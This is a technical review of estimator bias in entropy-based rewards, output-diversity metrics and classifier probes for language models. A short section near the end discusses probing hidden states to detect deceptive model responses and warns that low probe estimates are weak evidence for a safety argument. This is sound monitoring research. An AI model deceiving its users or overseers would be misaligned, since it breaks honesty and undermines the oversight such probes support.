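The reward overestimates the probability of a meaning because the count of responses with that meaning includes the response being scored. If a meaning has probability p, a response with that meaning receives an average reward of p + (1 − p)/n, where n is the total number of responses. With seven responses, the average reward is 0.23 for a meaning of probability 0.1 and 0.66 for one of probability 0.6.

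This bias has no effect on EMPO's updates. The reward equals 1/n plus (n − 1)/n times the share of the other responses that agree, and that share is an unbiased estimate of p. EMPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the constant 1/n and the factor (n − 1)/n.

EMPO also filters out questions whose plug-in entropy is too high or too low, and here the bias does matter. For a question with ten equally likely answers, the estimate averages 1.57 nats with 7 responses and 1.86 with 12. If the upper limit were 1.7 nats, the question would usually pass the filter with 7 responses and fail with 12. Developers who change the number of responses therefore need to reset the limits.

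A separate problem arises because GRPO compares responses with one another. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyse rewards that depend on the other responses to the same prompt. A response that agrees with others raises their rewards as well as its own. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so it counts this help to the others against the response. For a reward based on agreement or difference between pairs, the expected update keeps only this fraction of the correct weight:

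(n − 2) / [2(n − 1)]

The fraction is zero for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It approaches one half as n grows, so sampling more responses never removes the error.

EMPO rewards only agreement, so a lower weight mainly makes the updates smaller. The error matters more when a developer adds a bonus for variety to a reward for quality, because GRPO then gives the bonus too little weight. Gao, Shi and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of human answers to opinion surveys, with two responses per question. GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model converged on the majority answer. Their corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the total reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

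A developer might instead reward every response with the plug-in entropy of the whole set. Under GRPO this has no effect, because the rewards are all equal and subtracting their average leaves zero. With a corrected gradient, training would optimize the average plug-in entropy instead of the true entropy. With ten responses, increasing the number of equally likely answers from 100 to 1,000 raises the average plug-in entropy by only 0.055 nats, while the true entropy rises by 2.30 nats. A reward for variety would therefore do little to push the model beyond about 100 answers.

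Methods that use the model's own probabilities instead of counting answers avoid the plug-in bias. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled responses. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy in the model's predicted distribution. Different wordings of the same answer add to both quantities, so neither is semantic entropy.

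## Diversity metrics and the finding that alignment training narrows outputs

Many researchers have found that language models give less varied answers after alignment training. Rios-Sialer (2026) cites this finding in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* to argue that AI safety should treat the loss of variety as a central problem. The evidence comes from diversity metrics, which researchers often calculate from only 10 or 16 outputs per prompt. Most of these metrics depend on the number and length of the outputs, so a model can appear to have become more or less diverse merely because its answers are longer.

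### Counting words and phrases

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. As a text gets longer, it gains new words but also repeats old ones, so the type count (the number of different words) rises while distinct-1 falls. *Comparative Computational Analysis of Global Structure in Canonical, Non-Canonical and Non-Literary Texts* (2020) avoids the ratio of types to words for this reason and uses a measure that is less sensitive to length.

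Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is a common attempt to remove the effect of length. It divides the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally likely items:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

The adjustment is weak because real words are far from equally likely. When T is much smaller than V, the expected number of distinct tokens is close to T, so EAD is nearly the same as distinct-n. If 16 outputs from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens grow from 100 tokens each to 1,000, and the number of distinct tokens grows as the 0.7 power of the total length, distinct-1 falls by 50% and EAD by 46%.

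Self-BLEU measures overlap between a model's outputs. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the model's other outputs as references and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. Each additional output gives n-grams more chances to match, so larger sets look less varied unless the researcher fixes the number of references. Self-BLEU also depends on the length of the compared passages. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) compared texts from a model before and after nine rounds of training. Self-BLEU showed no consistent change over five training runs when passages ended at line breaks, but it fell in all five when passages were fixed at 50 tokens.

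*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting Self-BLEU, the repetition of long n-grams, and a compression ratio, which measures how much software can shrink the text. The three metrics correlate only weakly with one another, so each adds information.

### Hill numbers and the Vendi score

Ecologists express diversity as an effective number of species. The Hill number of order q is

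D(q) = (Σ p(x)^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The Hill number of order 0 is the number of possible outcomes. As the order q approaches 1, the Hill number approaches the exponential of the entropy in nats, and at order 2 it is 1/Σp(x)². If K outcomes are equally likely, the Hill number is K at every order. Otherwise, higher orders give more weight to common outcomes.

Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and otherwise picks from 100 equally likely alternatives. Training then reduces the alternatives to 10.

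| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 101 | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| After training | 11 | 6.3 | 3.64 |

Lower-order diversity metrics are the most sensitive to the loss of rare answers, but they are the hardest to estimate from a small sample because it misses most of those answers.

The Vendi score extends the order-1 Hill number to outputs that are similar without being identical. The researcher converts each of N outputs into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and builds a matrix of their pairwise cosine similarities. Dividing this matrix by N makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to N, when every pair has a similarity of 0, so 16 outputs cannot score above 16.

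When every similarity is either 0 or 1, each eigenvalue is the share of outputs in one group of identical outputs. The Vendi score is then the exponential of the plug-in entropy and has the same downward bias. The bias remains when outputs are partly similar. The table gives the Vendi score for two models, assuming that all pairs of outputs from the same model are equally similar.

| Similarity of each pair | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
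|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.88 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Neither model changes between the columns, but the ratio of their scores rises from 2.2 to 2.9.

The average distance between pairs of outputs, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, is unbiased even with two outputs, because each pair gives an unbiased estimate of the expected distance between two independent outputs.

### The pair-count estimator

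The same reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs fall into the same category. This probability is Σp(x)², the inverse of the order-2 Hill number. If n(x) of the N samples fall into category x, the share of matching pairs is

Σ n(x)[n(x) − 1] / [N(N − 1)]

Any two independent samples match with probability Σp(x)², so the fraction of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of that probability, even though some pairs have a sample in common. Shannon entropy has no unbiased estimator for a fixed number of samples.

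In the earlier ten-answer table, with counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, seven of the 45 pairs match, which gives 0.16. The plug-in estimate is 0.24, because squaring the frequencies also counts each answer as matching itself. For ten samples from ten equally likely answers, the plug-in estimate averages 0.19 and the pair count averages 0.10, the true value. The pair count for one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.045, but averaging over 500 such prompts reduces this to 0.002.

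Srivastava notes that the logarithm of the pair count is a biased estimate of the corresponding entropy. The negative logarithm is too high on average, and it is infinite if no pair matches. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the collision probabilities themselves, but these are not very sensitive to rare answers. In the Hill number example, training eliminates 90 of 101 answers, but the collision probability rises only from 0.253 to 0.275.

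The table shows how each measure responds when the model's underlying variety stays the same.

| Measure | More outputs | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Type count | Rises | Rises |
| Distinct-n | Falls | Falls |
| Self-BLEU against all other outputs | Rises (looks less varied) | Usually rises |
| Plug-in Hill numbers of meanings | Rise, most at order 0 | No fixed direction |
| Vendi score | Rises, up to N | No fixed direction |
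| Average pairwise distance | Same on average | No fixed direction |
| Pair-count collision probability | Same on average | No fixed direction |

### Rarefaction

Rarefaction makes samples of different sizes comparable by averaging a metric over random subsets of each larger sample, with every subset as large as the smallest sample. For example, random subsets of five of the ten answers in the earlier table contain 3.75 distinct meanings on average, while the full set contains six. This removes the artificial difference caused by unequal sample sizes, but real differences still appear smaller than they are when both samples are small.

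In rarefaction to equal coverage, the researcher shrinks the samples until the answers in each one cover the same share of their source's total probability. The sample from a more varied source therefore stays larger. The table compares a source of ten equally likely answers with one of 100.

| Method | Distinct answers, source of 10 | Distinct answers, source of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size (10 samples each) | 6.5 | 9.6 |
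| Equal coverage of 65% (10 and 105 samples) | 6.5 | 65 |

Only the second method recovers the tenfold difference. It requires many more samples from the varied source, and the researcher must estimate coverage from the number of singletons, which is unreliable with ten outputs per prompt. The resulting count also depends on the coverage level, so it measures relative diversity rather than the total number of answers a model could give.

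### The early evidence on RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and then RLHF. From each version, they sampled 16 summaries per post for 500 posts, using the same temperature. The RLHF version scored much lower on EAD and on the average distance between embeddings. A third metric, based on how often sentences from different outputs entail or contradict each other, did not differ meaningfully between the two versions.

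Small-sample bias can't explain this result. Both versions had the same number of outputs, and sample size doesn't bias the average pairwise distance. The difference was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues compared one summary of each post, so RLHF mainly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, reduced that variety further.

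Length is a more serious concern because Kirk and colleagues did not match it across outputs, and they warn that RLHF models tend to write longer ones, which can distort most diversity metrics. They saw no meaningful difference in diversity in their initial tests on instruction following, where answers are longer than summaries. They then focused on summarization because its results were clearer, so the published comparison may overstate how general the effect was.

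*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) matched both the number and the length of outputs. It compares four stages of OLMo-2-7B, an open model: the base model, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Each stage gave ten responses per prompt. The metric uses a language model to measure how surprising each response is given the earlier ones, so it doesn't rely on counts or embeddings. Diversity fell at every stage, and all three planned comparisons were statistically significant. It also fell on a length-matched subset of AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following prompts, so longer answers can't explain the whole decline. EAD and embedding distance showed the same decline on that subset.

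### Which stage of training narrows outputs

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each version produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, with the same sampling settings. The "Think" models learned to reason from examples written by two other models, and the "Instruct" models learned from a wider range of sources. The "RL-Zero" models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change in average pairwise distance as a percentage of the base model's value.

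| Training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity in the Olmo study came before reinforcement learning, so "RLHF reduces diversity" is too narrow a description. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested several model families and also found that supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. The reinforcement learning in the Olmo study used automatic rewards and no KL penalty, so its small effect on diversity may not carry over to training on human preferences.

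The number of samples affects the size of these results more than their direction. The average pairwise distance in the Olmo study, a measure with no small-sample bias, fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The earlier Vendi example used similarities of 0.68 and 0.88, which correspond to distances of 0.32 and 0.12, so the score would probably fall by a larger proportion with 64 outputs. Plug-in entropy computed from equal numbers of samples also usually understates a real loss, because its bias tends to shrink the gap between two sources.

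Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is semantic, not lexical, because EAD stayed level or rose. On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The fall in distance is strong evidence that the stories became more similar. The rise in EAD is harder to interpret, because outputs could run to 32,768 tokens, and a base model that rambles or repeats itself up to that limit would have a very low EAD. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length doesn't explain how the models rank on diversity, but one would have to compare texts of equal length to know how much of the lexical gain is real.

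### Diversity among good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their analysis on correct outputs alone, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10% on another (HumanEval). The HumanEval figure rests on little data. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, so at most 23 had at least one correct base answer, and measuring a distance requires two correct answers.

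Filtering out wrong answers also makes the sample sizes unequal. The base model had about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, with a Vendi score of 1.7. The trained models had about 15 correct answers on school arithmetic, and most of their Vendi scores on correct answers were between 1.3 and 1.6. If every pair is equally similar, a score of 1.7 from eight answers corresponds to about 1.9 from fifteen. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers would therefore probably show a larger loss of diversity. The average pairwise distance avoids this bias, but it still leaves out prompts with fewer than two correct answers, so the base model's average may cover an easier set of prompts.

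A different definition of diversity can reverse the comparison. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-trained models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs. This is compatible with the finding that alignment training narrows outputs. If training makes good answers more frequent, a fixed number of attempts can produce more distinct good answers, even if any two of them are more alike than before.

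### The diversity of claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety in factual claims rather than in wording. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 prompts per topic. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and an entailment classifier helped group claims with the same meaning. For each topic, they calculated the order-1 Hill number of the groups.

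They chose rarefaction to equal coverage because equal numbers of claims would flatter the less varied models. Their coverage estimate refines Good's formula by also using f₂, the number of groups seen exactly twice:

C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of claims. For the ten-answer table, this gives 0.62 instead of 0.60. On each topic, Wright and colleagues cut the models' samples down to the lowest coverage any model had reached.

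Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while up to 40 web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. Web search's true lead is probably larger, because the search results had much lower coverage than the models' outputs, and a researcher can lower a sample's coverage by discarding data but can't raise it.

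Giving models search results raised their diversity by about 657 effective claims, from a base of 940. Compared with medium-sized models, small models averaged 219 more effective claims and large models averaged 186 fewer.

Grouping errors could affect these numbers in ways that rarefaction can't correct. In a check by a language model, 13.8% of the claims that belonged in a group were missing from it. As with semantic entropy, wrongly splitting a group raises the measured diversity. If the varied prose of many web authors causes more of these errors than a single model's prose does, web search will look more diverse than it is.

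The rise in diversity over time is compatible with the evidence that alignment training narrows outputs. Wright and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with one another, and a newer model's outputs can be more varied than its predecessor's but less varied than those of its own base model. They also pooled answers to 200 different prompts about a topic, whereas most of the alignment studies sampled answers to the same prompt repeatedly.

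### Models compared with their training data

Some narrowing may occur before alignment training begins. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took short fragments from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and compared the original continuations with ones the models generated. The fragments were three to five tokens long and the continuations two to four. Their main score is a conditional version of the Vendi score:

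exp[H(fragment and continuation) − H(fragment)]

where H is the entropy of the eigenvalues. The human and generated samples share the same fragments and have the same size, so the second term is identical for both.

With 20,000 samples, the training data for OLMo scored 339. The model scored 297 when it sampled from its full distribution and 219 when it always chose the most probable token. Distinct-2 was 0.71 for the training data, 0.56 for full sampling and 0.28 for the most probable tokens. Pythia and GPT-Neo showed the same pattern.

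The scores kept rising between 5,000 and 20,000 samples, and they rose faster for the training data, so the gap generally widened. Wu and Farnia saw the same trend in images. With 10,000 samples, real images from a captioned collection scored 28.5, and images that the model SDXL generated from the captions scored 22.5. With 20,000, the scores were 40.5 and 30.3. The real images' lead grew from 27% to 34%, although the collection and the model were the same. The direction of the difference is consistent, but its measured size applies only to the number of samples used.

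The text experiment may have a problem that a larger sample won't correct. A model may treat a fragment of a few tokens as the start of a document, while most fragments in the training data come from the middle of one. In a separate test with 16-token continuations, OLMo's average gap shrank from 35 to 12 as the fragments grew from 8 to 32 tokens. Longer fragments also allow less varied continuations, so the test doesn't establish how much the missing context matters.

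### Fewer words, more evenly used

The same texts can even appear to gain or lose diversity depending on the metric and the text length. An experiment by Srivastava shows this, although it did not involve alignment training. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on its own output for nine rounds, sampling from its full distribution each time. The table compares texts from before and after the nine rounds.

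| Length of each text | Number of different words | Collision entropy |
|---|---|---|
| About 48,000 to 70,000 words | 43% lower | 0.94 bits higher |
| 13,000 words | 24% lower | 0.91 bits higher |
| 1,000 words or fewer | Higher | – |

Collision entropy is −log₂ of the collision probability. It rose because the model used its most common words less often. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, and the original model's ten most common words accounted for the entire fall in collision probability. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, collision entropy fell as well.

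The difference in type counts changes direction because the count in a short text depends mainly on how evenly a model uses its words, while the count in a long text depends more on how many words it has. Suppose one source produces the same word half the time and otherwise picks evenly from 1,000 others, and a second source picks evenly from 300. In 100 words, the first uses about 50 different words and the second 85. In 10,000 words, the first uses 994 and the second 300. If both were rarefied to a single size, either source could appear more diverse, depending on the size chosen.

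Sampling error can't explain the rise in collision entropy. Srivastava estimated the bias at 0.013 bits for 13,000 words, while collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits. The type count and collision entropy measure different properties, so a better estimator would not make them agree. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU hardly changed, even though the model had become much worse at predicting human text.

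Srivastava recommends reporting entropies of several orders at a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality. The quality measure is necessary because the model also used fewer words, and used them more evenly, after fine-tuning on human text, which improved its predictions.

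## Probing: mutual information measured with a trained classifier

A probe's predicted probabilities on new examples give an estimate of the mutual information between a model's hidden states and a label, such as whether a statement the model has processed is true. Unlike the count-based estimate, this estimate is usually too low.

### The probe's loss as a lower bound

Call the label T and the hidden state R. The information is H(T) − H(T|R), and the second term depends on the true probabilities p(t|r), which nobody knows. The probe supplies approximations, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(t|r) over held-out examples, the labelled examples that the researcher kept out of training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that this average has two parts:

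cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average of D(p‖q)

Here D(p‖q) compares the true and predicted label probabilities for each hidden state. Subtracting both sides from the label entropy gives

H(T) − cross-entropy = I(T;R) − average of D(p‖q)

KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate on the left is, on average, at most the true information. This holds for any probe, however poor, if the held-out examples are independent of the training data. A particular held-out set can still give too high a value by chance, and near-duplicate texts in the training and held-out sets can make the estimate too high on average.

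If half of all statements are true, and the best possible prediction from any hidden state is right 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that always picks the more likely label but assigns it 99% instead of 90% has the same accuracy, but gives an estimate of only 0.32 bits. At 99.9% the estimate is almost zero, and at 99.99% it is −0.33 bits. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prove that accuracy only loosely constrains the estimate. For two equally common labels, 90% accuracy allows any estimate below 0.9 bits, with no lower limit unless the probe's probabilities have one. A researcher can correct this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities on another set of labelled examples.

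Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, because it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information. Many researchers had preferred simple probes, arguing that a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states encode.

### Too few training examples

A probe can underestimate mutual information because its form is wrong, as when a linear probe is fitted to a nonlinear relation, or because it had too few training examples. More data fixes only the second problem.

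For a probe of the right form with d adjustable weights and n training examples, a standard approximation for the average D(p‖q) is d/(2n) nats when n is much larger than d. The held-out estimate is too low by this amount on average, and the estimate from the training data is too high by the same amount because training also fits the weights to chance patterns in those examples. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, each error is about 0.05 nats (0.07 bits).

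When a probe has fewer training examples than input dimensions, the training data are useless for measuring information. A linear classifier on 4,096-dimensional hidden states can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If the two labels are equally common, the mutual information estimated from the training data is then 1 bit, the maximum, even if the labels were assigned at random.

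The upward bias of count-based mutual information is a special case of the bias from scoring a probe on its own training data. Here the probe stores the label frequencies for each discrete state.

### The entropy of the labels

The estimate also needs H(T), which researchers usually compute from label frequencies. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), for example, uses the plug-in estimate from held-out data. The plug-in estimate's usual downward bias lowers the information estimate further. For two labels and 1,000 examples, the error is 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. For 100 labels and 500 examples, it is about 0.1 nats, and the Miller–Madow correction is worth applying. The error cancels when a researcher compares layers using the same labelled examples.

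If the researcher chose equal numbers of true and false statements, the label entropy is exactly 1 bit and doesn't need to be estimated. But the mutual information estimate then applies only to that mixture. If 1% of a deployed model's responses are deceptive, the label entropy is 0.08 bits, so a hidden state can carry at most 0.08 bits about whether a response is deceptive.

### Comparisons between layers and models

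The error in the difference between two probes' estimates is the difference between two KL divergences, so it can have either sign. Suppose one representation has 50 dimensions and carries 0.45 nats about a label, while another has 1,000 dimensions and carries 0.50. Under the d/2n approximation, linear probes trained on 5,000 examples would give about 0.45 and 0.40 nats, which is the wrong order. With 50,000 examples they would give 0.45 and 0.49. The ranking becomes correct at about 10,000 examples. Comparisons within one model are less affected when the layers have equal width, because their penalties for dimension are similar.

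Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) measured such a reversal on images of handwritten digits in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They trained the same kind of neural-network probe on three representations of each image. The table lists the probes' losses converted into information estimates in nats, taking the label entropy as log 10, or 2.30.

| Representation | Dimensions | 60 training images | 31,936 training images |
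|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on photographs | 784 | 1.42 | 2.25 |
| Raw pixels | 784 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Compressed code from an autoencoder | 8 | 1.60 | 2.17 |

The eight-dimensional code is best with 60 images and worst with 31,936. Its early lead comes partly from its small width and partly from the autoencoder's earlier training on images of digits. Both other representations are functions of the pixels, so by the data processing inequality they cannot have more mutual information with the digit than the pixels do. The estimates violate this at 60 images, and at 31,936 the estimate for the photograph features is still higher than the estimate for the pixels.

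The same contradiction appears with language models. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with vectors for the word alone. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the vector for the word alone. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages.

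Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that estimates can fall as a probe receives more dimensions of the same vector, even though the true information can't. They blame overfitting and their assumption that the vectors follow normal distributions. More data would not correct errors from that assumption. To limit the problem, they report the highest estimate among the subsets of dimensions they tried. This is sensible, but the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be slightly too high.

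Choi and colleagues probed a 24-layer speech model for which of 76 words a recording contained. The linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. Fine-tuning all the later layers as part of the probe raised the estimates and made the peak much smaller, so the early layers probably contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. Part of the rise from the early to the middle layers could still be real, because the data processing inequality rules out an increase only for a layer's complete output, and Choi and colleagues averaged each layer's output over time. Probes that read a language model's hidden state at one token can also find a real increase, because later layers can bring in information from other tokens.

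### The log N limit

A probe gives a lower bound on average. One might want a stronger guarantee, a number computed from N samples that is almost certainly below the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such a number can't be large. If a method's result is below the true information with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution, then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, its result is at most

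2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. For 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or 33.8 bits. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof uses the birthday problem. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed lower bound on information is also one on entropy. For N samples, the proof replaces a distribution over a vast number of rare outcomes with one over a much smaller set, whose size is a large multiple of N². With 10,000 samples, the smaller set could have five billion outcomes, and the samples would still almost never contain a repeat, so they would look the same as before. But the entropy of the new distribution is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that must be right for both distributions can't give a lower bound above the smaller entropy.

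Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, give a related limit of log n for a KL divergence estimated from n samples of each distribution. The reason is again that the sample can miss a rare event. If q is a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/n, the divergence from p to q is at most log n, but more than a quarter of samples of size n from q will contain no draws from p.

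These theorems limit what an estimator can guarantee, and an estimator without a guarantee can do better. McAllester and Stratos fit one model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtract the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. In a simulation with a true value of 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2, while a popular contrastive method gave 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size of 128. On real data, their method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits after they shuffled the pairs. Both cross-entropies are too high and the errors partly cancel, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

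The log N limit hardly affects probes for labels with few classes. A label with two values carries at most 1 bit, far below the limit of 33.8 bits, and the researcher knows the list of possible labels, so the distribution is not arbitrary. The remaining uncertainty is in the probe's cross-entropy, which is an ordinary average. If the probe never assigns a label a probability below 1%, a confidence interval given by McAllester and Stratos puts the average from 10,000 held-out examples within 0.09 bits of its true value with 95% confidence. The limit matters when the target has very many values, such as the whole text the model has read.

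### Probes for truth and deception

Alignment researchers often probe for a binary property, such as whether a statement is true or a response is deceptive. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used a logistic regression probe to predict whether an answer was correct.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 responses, half of them deceptive, and trains a probe on the hidden states from 800. If the probe is right about 90% of the time on the other 200 and its confidence is accurate, as in the first example, the estimate is 0.53 bits, with a 95% interval of about ±0.13 bits. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry information about the label. Limited training data usually makes the estimate too low, so a better estimator would be unlikely to change this conclusion.

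A low estimate is much weaker evidence. It could mean that the model does not represent deception, or that 800 examples were too few to find the pattern among thousands of dimensions. A safety argument that relies on a low estimate therefore needs a learning curve to show whether the estimate was still rising as the training set grew.

No estimator can identify which property of the responses the probe has detected. If the deceptive responses in the dataset are longer or cover different topics, the hidden states do carry information about the label, but possibly only through length or topic.

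### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic problem for mutual information as a measure of what hidden states encode. If no two sentences produce the same vector, the vector determines the sentence, so it carries exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. A perfect estimator would then give the same answer for every such representation. Most researchers instead want to know how easily a probe can extract the information.

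Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the probe part of the definition. The researcher chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The conditional V-entropy H_V(T|R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve using R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without R. The V-information is

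I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

The predictor family must include predictors that ignore R, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If the family includes every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when data is processed. For example, an encrypted message and its public key together determine the original text, so they carry as much mutual information about its topic as the text itself, but a practical text classifier can use only the decrypted version. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which uses V-information to compare representations, notes that its value from one variable to another can differ from its value in the reverse direction.

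For a linear probe, the gap between linear and nonlinear predictors no longer counts as an error, because the definition includes it, but the error from limited training data remains. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges on the true V-information, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for families of limited complexity. However, their estimator fits and scores the predictors on the same data, so with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 coin-toss labels it would give 1 bit for a linear family whose true V-information is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its error bound is very wide when the family is complex relative to the sample. Scoring on held-out data is safer, but it brings back the downward bias.

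### Description length

Another approach is to measure how much data or how complex a probe it takes to learn the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Their online code works as follows:

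1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at log₂ K bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels transmitted so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities, at a cost of −log₂ q bits per label.
4. They retrain and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time, until the receiver has every label.

The total is the area under the learning curve, so a representation scores well if a probe can learn from it quickly. A second version directly counts the information in the probe's weights and ranked the layers in the same order.

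Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an early language model whose layer 0 represents each word without its context. They used about 950,000 words with part-of-speech tags. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorizing words.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
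|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but the code for them is much longer because the probe needs more data to learn them. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The method is still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

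Code length still depends on the size of the dataset. When Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo comparison with 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code. With 474,838 examples, it had the longest and layer 1 had the shortest. They propose fixing a target loss and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. For the digits, with a target of 0.1 nats, the probe needed 3,395 images with the photograph features and 31,936 with the pixels, and it did not reach the target with the autoencoder's code. With only 60 images, the result for every representation is "more than 60", so the method does not rank them prematurely. However, the researcher has to choose the target.

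Whitney and colleagues also define a surplus description length, which is the loss above the target summed over the whole learning curve. They describe it as bounded even when the target is the lowest possible loss. But if the excess loss after i examples is about d/(2i), the total after n examples is about (d/2) ln n, which grows without limit. Setting the target slightly above the lowest possible loss keeps the total bounded, because the probe reaches the target after a finite number of examples.

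### Bayesian mutual information

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines Bayesian mutual information, which depends explicitly on the amount of data. A learner starts with a prior over the probe's weights and updates it on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the learner's expected loss on new labels without the hidden states, minus its expected loss with them. Both losses are cross-entropies under the true distribution, so the learner's mistakes affect the value.

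The value is zero before any data if the learner's initial predictions with and without the hidden states agree. As N grows, it converges on the mutual information if the probe can represent the true relation, and otherwise on the V-information for that kind of probe. In between it can be negative, because a learner with little data may predict worse with the hidden states than without them. The standard held-out estimate is very similar, except that its baseline is the entropy of the labels instead of a prediction learned from the same N examples. The shortfall that biases an estimate of mutual information downward is therefore part of what this value measures, which is how much a learner can extract after N examples.

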